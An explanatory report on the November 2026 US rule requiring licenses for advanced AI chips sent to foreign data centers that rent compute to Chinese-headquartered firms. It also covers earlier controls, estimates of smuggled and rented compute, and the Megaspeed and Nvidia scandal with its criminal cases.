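# The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced AI chips abroad

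## How US export controls on AI chips work, and what the November 2026 rule changed

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips through export controls, which are license requirements on goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has required a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. But a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a rack of Nvidia servers could still rent the same servers over a network from a data center in another country, because no controlled item went to China or to a Chinese owner. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026,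 is meant to prevent this. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

### What the regulations cover

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it keep a list of controlled items and forbid unauthorized shipments of them. The act also lets BIS change the rules without first publishing a proposal for comment (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). BIS has therefore issued most of its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect at once but may be revised as the agency collects comments. Companies have complained about this. When commenters asked for longer notice, BIS (2023) replied in its October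 2023 chip rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile parts.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a license. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Goods that only pass through a country on the way count as an export to the final destination. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14* defines a reexport as sending an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's end user or end use within one foreign country. Shipping a server from California to Malaysia is therefore an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to Thailand, that is a reexport, and if the buyer sells it to another user in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer.

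None of these definitions covers an engineer in Shanghai logging in to a server in Malaysia. BIS took the same view in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which put the supply of computing capacity through the cloud outside the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The EAR also reach goods that have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a shipment from Taiwan to China never touches American soil. The legal link is the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip made abroad falls under the EAR in either of two cases:

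- The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software.
- The chip comes from a factory that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, or that has a "major component" which is.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can be enough for US export controls to apply. Because advanced chip factories depend on American tools, the controls can apply to practically every leading AI chip.

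Whether the sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The November 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule applied to AI chips only when they were bound for certain countries or for companies headquartered in China and similar places. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS later made the scope worldwide and that the November 2026 rule keeps it so. A control on data centers "wherever located" would have little effect without worldwide scope.

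### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks consist largely of this step. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with.

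The Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for example, according to *nvidia dc chips comparison*. Its MacTOPS is half of that, about 494.5, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on which precision its maker advertises. Nvidia's newer B200, for example, runs at 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, and all three give a TPP of 36,000.

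Groups of chips are measured by aggregate TPP. Under the license instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, applicants calculate this by adding up the TPP of each chip. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

TPP does not measure memory, which strongly affects how well a chip performs in practice. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 has the same logic die as the H100 and so nearly the same TPP, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running finished models. BIS has therefore added a separate limit on memory bandwidth to some of its rules.

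The EAR sort controlled goods into numbered categories. The two most relevant here are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain the stronger of those chips. A chip falls into the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The second test stops designers from avoiding the control by making small, fast chips that customers could buy in larger numbers. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-center chips. Similar hardware listed elsewhere for another reason, such as a server with strong encryption, carries the suffix ".z" and faces the same controls.

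### Who needs a license, and how BIS decides

China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong but not Macau, which is why the rules often use the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5".

Since October 2023, the license requirement has depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, as well as on where the chips are sent. Otherwise, a company in Beijing could easily avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and having the chips delivered there. Such a subsidiary needs a license for the same chips that a Singaporean-owned firm in Singapore could buy without one until November 2026.

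Many of these requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids them, so a seller who takes care never to ask who will use the servers may still be found to have knowledge. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to look further, and added five of them in October 2023.

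BIS and other agencies review each license application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular buyer, use and quantity without presuming denial, though approval is not guaranteed. The policy also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms seldom apply when they will probably be refused.

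### Controls on physical shipments, 2022 to 2026

The rule of October 7, 2022 created categories 3A090 and 4A090 and required licenses to send items in those categories to China. BIS extended this requirement to Macau in January 2023. The October rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. BIS justified the rule on military grounds, saying that advanced AI models could help design weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and could be used for high-tech surveillance.

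The first version controlled a chip only if it was fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly full computing power, and sold them legally in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and introduced TPP and performance density. It said the change was needed to catch chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

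The 2023 rule also required licenses for additional countries that BIS considered a diversion risk, meaning that legally exported chips might end up with a user who could not have received them lawfully. BIS generally presumed approval for those countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It presumed denial for China itself.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025 its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set checks for the foundries that manufacture chips and the companies that package them. BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month, a plan for worldwide licensing that it never enforced.

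The controls had mostly tightened until the January 2026 rule loosened some of them. The rule took effect on January 15 and moved exports of the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200's TPP is too high.

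This was a large step. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. A study from the same month, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), estimated that the policy changes then proposed could shrink the performance gap created by US controls from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

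Some of the conditions BIS attached protect American customers rather than national security in the narrow sense. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US order or take foundry capacity away from chips for US users. Total exports of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers since the product's launch.

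Other conditions concern the chips and their users. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must carry out tests there on samples from each shipment. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify. The buyer must not be a military user, and must screen out military users who might access the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. These conditions show that BIS already treated remote access as a risk, but they applied only to chips it had licensed for China.

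The January rule left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese-headquartered companies that want the same chips outside China. Oddly, a company in Shenzhen can apply for H200s at home and get case-by-case review, but if its subsidiary applies for them in Malaysia, BIS presumes denial. Before November 2026, the obvious alternative for such a subsidiary was renting the chips, which required no license.

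### The November 2026 rule in brief

The November 2026 rule has four parts. The first, which BIS calls "a logical extension of existing controls", requires a license for advanced AI chips when the exporter, reexporter or transferor knows the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review these applications case by case. The second part requires a license to send the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the parties meet reporting requirements. The third gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip, and the fourth formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier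 rules used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", which BIS attributes to Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". BIS (2026) dated its press release November 15. It filed the rule for public inspection on November 16 and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on November 19, when it took effect. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

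## How Chinese companies rented American chips abroad before the rule

Suppose that, before November 2026, a Malaysian-owned firm bought several thousand of Nvidia's best chips for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The seller needed no license because the firm had no Chinese parent. The firm then leased the machines to a developer in Beijing, whose engineers uploaded their data and code, trained a model and downloaded it to China. The chips stayed in the data center, and the Malaysian firm still owned them. BIS then interpreted its regulations as treating such a lease as a service rather than an export.

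### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

That reading goes back to a four-page letter about services that stored customers' data or ran preset programs for them. A correspondent had asked BIS in October 2008 whether supplying computing power over the internet was subject to the EAR. BIS (2009) answered that it was not, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the system, that could be an export in its own right.

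Under the letter, a provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a customer sent the data it had computed abroad, the provider was not the exporter, because the customer received the main benefit of sending it.

The one limit BIS set was that Americans needed a license to provide any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But the correspondent had told BIS that providers could not see which programs their customers ran, so providers would seldom have known enough to need a license.

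BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned online stores whose customers use software on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS decided that this involves no export of software. It also restated its 2009 finding on computing capacity but added little to it. DeButts (2014) counted the opinion as BIS's third on cloud services.

BIS wrote neither opinion with thousands of AI chips in mind. In 2009 it excused cloud providers from a separate rule that kept nationals of five countries off certain computers, reasoning that nobody could tell which machine a cloud customer was using. That reasoning hardly applies to a cluster leased to one company for months. But BIS's central argument, that the provider ships nothing to the user, applies equally to dedicated and shared clusters. The November 2026 rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it,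 according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

### Who owned, financed and rented the chips

Usually, a data-center operator from outside China bought the chips and sold access to them as a cloud service. The technology site TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models abroad this way, typically on Nvidia chips related to the H100 and the older A100. A data-center executive in Singapore called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use state-of-the-art hardware and comply with American rules.

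Some of the financing came from China. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, a Singaporean operator from which it rented chips, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Grunewald comments that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. But the legal test was where the owner and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, and a lender is neither. A Chinese customer could therefore in principle finance a foreign data center and rent all of its capacity without becoming the owner under the regulations.

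Chinese companies were renting restricted chips early on. The speech-recognition company iFlytek got access to A100s through cloud providers and other third parties, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023). Later, some Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their data on hard drives in their suitcases and trained models there on rented Nvidia servers, as Zuhair described in *After Smuggling Chips, China's AI Engineers Now Sneak Hard Drives Into Malaysia*.

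People in the industry said companies were taking their data to Southeast Asia and the Middle East because smuggling chips into China had become harder, partly due to American pressure. The news site OODA Loop, which carried this account, also quoted Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, as saying that remote access "was something we were consistently concerned about." If the account is right, smuggling and renting are partly substitutes, so stricter enforcement against one increases demand for the other.

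Renting also gave Chinese developers a way to use hardware they could not realistically buy. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese AI companies began negotiating for access to Nvidia's Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East after Nvidia introduced the data-center platform in January 2026. Because they would be renting the systems, a change in American rules could cut them off.

### How much compute was rented, and how much smuggled

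Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The two should be considered separately because smuggling was already illegal, the November 2026 rule is mainly about renting, and the evidence on smuggling is much better than that on renting.

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The paper measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, based on its 8-bit speed. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

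Epoch AI reached this number from two directions, on the reasoning that someone must first divert every smuggled chip from a lawful supply chain and then sell it in China:

- **Diversion.** The researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute comes to light, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was a median of about 530,000.
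- **Resale.** They multiplied the estimated number of vendors in China's gray market by the estimated number of chips each one sold in a year, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through such vendors. The result was a median of about 700,000.

The final figure combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one from the diversion side. The two methods agree fairly well, but the detection rate, which has a large effect on the total, is close to a guess. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged compute: the servers that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro are accused of diverting, and the chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China.

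Earlier estimates support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they seem to, because they share some assumptions with Epoch AI's. In a paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work into 2025 and estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS paper and thanked both Grunewald and Fist for comments.

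Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale. Individually traced shipments add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, and considered this almost certainly an undercount.

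These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, for which most available estimates are bounds. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud providers hold, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. After accounting for what US AI labs rent, it estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is best read as a ceiling on what was available, since those providers have many other customers. The paper's main conclusion is that the amount is unknown, because cloud providers do not publish it or, as far as the author knows, give it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also argues that the US government cannot know how China uses foreign compute unless cloud providers have to identify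 their customers.

Combining Grunewald's total with Epoch AI's medians gives a rough split between smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, besides the 660,000 smuggled. For smuggled and rented chips together to make up 45 to 50 percent of all the compute available to Chinese companies, the companies would have to be renting roughly 320,000 to 540,000 more. Rented chips would then be about 15 to 23 percent of that compute, and smuggled chips a little under 30 percent. If the companies instead rented the lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents, rented and smuggled chips would each make up just over a quarter.

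This arithmetic is only illustrative, because it mixes figures for the end of 2025 with a claim about November 2026 and ignores the wide uncertainty in the smuggling estimate. But it suggests that renting was a large source of compute for China, probably comparable to smuggling, and that "almost half" is a plausible total.

Renting and smuggling are also harder to separate in practice than in the estimates. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, according to Grunewald. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, those chips were both smuggled and rented, and a control on foreign data centers would not affect them. In other cases, a foreign company buys chips supposedly for its own data centers and sends them on to China. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received about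 $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

### Earlier attempts to restrict renting

When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it said it was concerned that China might use rented computing infrastructure to undermine them. But it asked for public comments instead of changing the rules on renting, as CSIS pointed out at the time.

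#### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

A few months later the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers were. The proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out servers on which customers run their own software. Providers would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check and report customers in the same way.

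The proposal came from a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American servers, and it kept that focus. It would have let the department restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, but a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model would have faced only an identity check and perhaps a report. More importantly, it covered only American providers and resellers of their services, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian operator with its own Nvidia servers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the measure as a proposal in a summary based on a March 2025 copy.

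#### The guidance of May 2025

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) came closer to the rental business. BIS described it as an update to its previous advisory opinions, and warned that three activities might require a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a data-center operator that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country;
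- transferring chips that an operator already has, so that they can be used for such training;
- an American's providing support or services for such training.

All three also applied only if the person knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence purpose. A data center could therefore still train a chatbot for Alibaba, and the statement did not mention running models that were already trained. BIS had already applied a weapons exception to computing services in 2009, but in 2025 it explicitly connected the weapons and military-intelligence controls to AI training and to sales of chips to the data centers that do it. It also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

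Guidance for chip sellers, published the same day, went further than the license requirement. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed as a red flag a cloud provider that could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. BIS also suggested that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they were not training models for any Chinese company, and look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. Cloud providers had no general legal duty to make such an attestation. A cautious seller might have refused a data center that rented to Chinese developers, while a less cautious competitor with no reason to suspect a military use could lawfully sell to it.

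#### The H200 policy of January 2026

The conditions for selling H200s to China were stricter about remote use, and they covered models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves. BIS required a list of remote customers. It also made exporters verify that, without BIS's authorization, a Chinese cloud provider would not pass on the weights of those models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not disclosed in the license application. The provider could not give military users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

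But the conditions did not apply to chips rented abroad, and few H200s were shipped. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expected even these conditions to be hard to audit once the chips were in China. Its paper *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the limits on shipments. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to bring remote access under export-control law.

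#### The statement of May 31, 2026

The last of these measures concerned the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which had been in force since November 17, 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the more powerful chips, into a new section of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and some companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed as well.

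On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, alleging that nothing now restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the license requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries was still in force. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also applied to servers containing the chips.

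Some in the administration did not accept this account. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described an internal dispute over whether the government had accidentally left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times said the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came little more than a year after the May 2025 announcement, so that figure cannot be right if the gap began with the announcement.

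BIS has the better legal argument, since the requirement never left the regulations and an agency does not repeal a rule by declining to enforce it. But a gap in practice is quite possible. BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce a rule that now contained the requirement, and it took a year to explain which part of the rule it meant. The guidance also told "bona fide" data-center operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had. That assurance makes more sense if BIS thought some operators had received chips without the necessary license. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

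Even on BIS's reading, the guidance did not restrict renting. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that by August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice.

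## Megaspeed, Nvidia and the resignation of Jensen Huang

Only specialists paid much attention to the renting of chips to Chinese companies until the autumn of 2026, when a scandal broke involving Megaspeed, one of the largest firms in the business. US officials already suspected the Singaporean operator, whose customers included Alibaba, of sending chips into China. Then newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies believed a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was working for Beijing, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, BIS announced the November 2026 rule on November 15, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

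### A new company with 136,000 Nvidia chips

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and had no revenue that year. In 2024 its revenue was more than $294 million and its total assets grew roughly 90-fold, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited in the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026).

Grunewald cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. The chip count is more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks mainland China has received under the new licenses. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*, attributes $4.8 billion of server purchases between June 2024 and February 2026 to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Adding the two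 dollar figures would probably count many of the same servers twice.

Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia made it an official Cloud Partner, which Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. He is puzzled that Nvidia sold so much to Megaspeed and made it a partner so quickly.

It is also unclear whether Megaspeed was a Singaporean company. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba's reported loan was another link to China. If Megaspeed had its headquarters in China, its purchases may have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, because of the license requirement for companies headquartered in China. But a company's directors can live in a different country from its headquarters.

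### Missing chips

Megaspeed's rental business is well documented, and it was generally lawful under BIS's interpretation of the regulations at the time, provided Megaspeed was not a Chinese company. Megaspeed says it follows US export law. Nvidia openly treated the company as a partner.

Sending the chips into China without a license would have been a crime, and Megaspeed denies doing so. The allegation became public in 2025. Singapore said it was investigating, and that December Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of such exports.

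According to Mills, the Commerce Department opened an investigation after inspectors found Nvidia equipment still sealed at Megaspeed's Malaysian data center. Mills takes this as a sign that the equipment was going somewhere else. Mills may be right, but a company receiving billions of dollars of servers in a short time might also not have installed them all yet.

Nvidia's own audit, conducted in late 2025 at the US government's request, is harder to explain away. Nvidia found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips but could not find the other 50,000. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, writes that Nvidia also told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and in early November 2026 Jensen Huang said the company had "counted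 every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It also had an interest in the result, since missing chips would reflect badly on its choice of customer.

In the largest allegation, two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is almost five times the number Nvidia could not find in its audit. It is unclear how many of these chips, if any, Megaspeed bought.

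### Huang's resignation and return

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered Jensen Huang's close relationship with Alice Huang and determined that she was passing information directly to Beijing. China denied trying to ensnare him. Megaspeed later said that Alice Huang had left the company in 2025 and had no current role there, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

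The relationship was relevant to export policy for two reasons. Jensen Huang had lobbied Washington to loosen the limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China, and had won President Trump's approval for the H200. Nvidia had also been checking for the government whether Megaspeed still had its chips. If the reports are right, the government was relying on Nvidia to investigate a customer whose former executive had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang. While Alice Huang was in detention in Singapore, Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed.

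On November 8, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation overseen by a committee of independent directors. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised. President Trump announced the same day that the FBI was investigating.

Huang also emailed employees that day. In the message, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*, he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate with the investigation. He did not mention Alice Huang or Megaspeed. *Nvidia investigates after CEO admits affair linked to spy reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) and other news articles reported that he had admitted a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, but the Associated Press could not independently confirm this. He did not admit to breaking export law or to knowing of any work she may have done for Chinese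 intelligence.

Nvidia announced that the board's independent members had hired Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation. Kim is a former acting head of the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, which had brought the criminal case over diverted Supermicro servers earlier that year.

Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on November 12, shortly after the investigation began. The day before, the New York Times had reported that he had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who worked under him, and the board had met to consider removing him. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Soon after the stock market opened, Nvidia's shares were down more than 12 percent, a drop worth about $500 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).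 The resignation is weak evidence about what happened to the chips, because no investigation had reached a conclusion and the last report before he resigned was about his conduct inside the company.

Megaspeed issued its first statement on the scandal the same day. It said it had been cooperating with BIS and had hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Less than a week earlier, Jensen Huang had said that Nvidia had already counted all of them. Even if the second count was meant only to persuade outsiders, it suggests that Megaspeed did not expect Nvidia's assurance to be enough.

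On November 18 Harvey Jones, the new chairman of Nvidia's board, ruled out Huang's return. Five days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). Nvidia said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk, but did not say what the input was. Trump called the decision "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

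The board's investigation continued after his return. Nvidia also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks, and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

Political trouble continued after Huang was reinstated. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reported on November 25 that lawmakers and state officials were asking whether Nvidia had skirted the export rules. Hearings were due the following week, and Trump had said a pardon for Huang was an option, according to *'I made some terrible mistakes'* (Dina, 2026). *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) noted that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

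### The criminal cases

The smuggling allegation became more serious on December 8, when prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. In March 2026 they had charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Supermicro sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others with conspiring to divert Nvidia-based servers to China. A superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, now added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao.

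Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and helped coordinate shipments to China. He allegedly used companies he controlled to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a multibillion-dollar conspiracy and says that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The three charges carry a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

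Megaspeed, Alice Huang and Jensen Huang are not defendants. Prosecutors still have to prove their case, but they have now made specific accusations in court about servers bought for Megaspeed. Previously, the public evidence was mostly an incomplete audit and statements from unnamed people.

If Shao's companies acted as fronts, as alleged, and ordered servers in their own names, the chips in those servers might not have been among the 136,000 that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed. Nvidia could then have found every chip on its list while other servers bought for Megaspeed went to China.

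It also complicates the estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's two largest cases are the Supermicro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips, which it counted separately. If some of the missing chips were in the Supermicro servers, Epoch AI's total counts them twice. If Shao's orders were separate from Megaspeed's recorded imports, there is no double counting, but Megaspeed was involved in buying more servers than the customs records suggest.

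Another claim reported on December 8 has a weaker basis. *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* (Holt, 2026) relayed a report that Alice Huang was not the only Megaspeed executive in contact with China's spy agency. This allegation is not one of the three charges against Shao.

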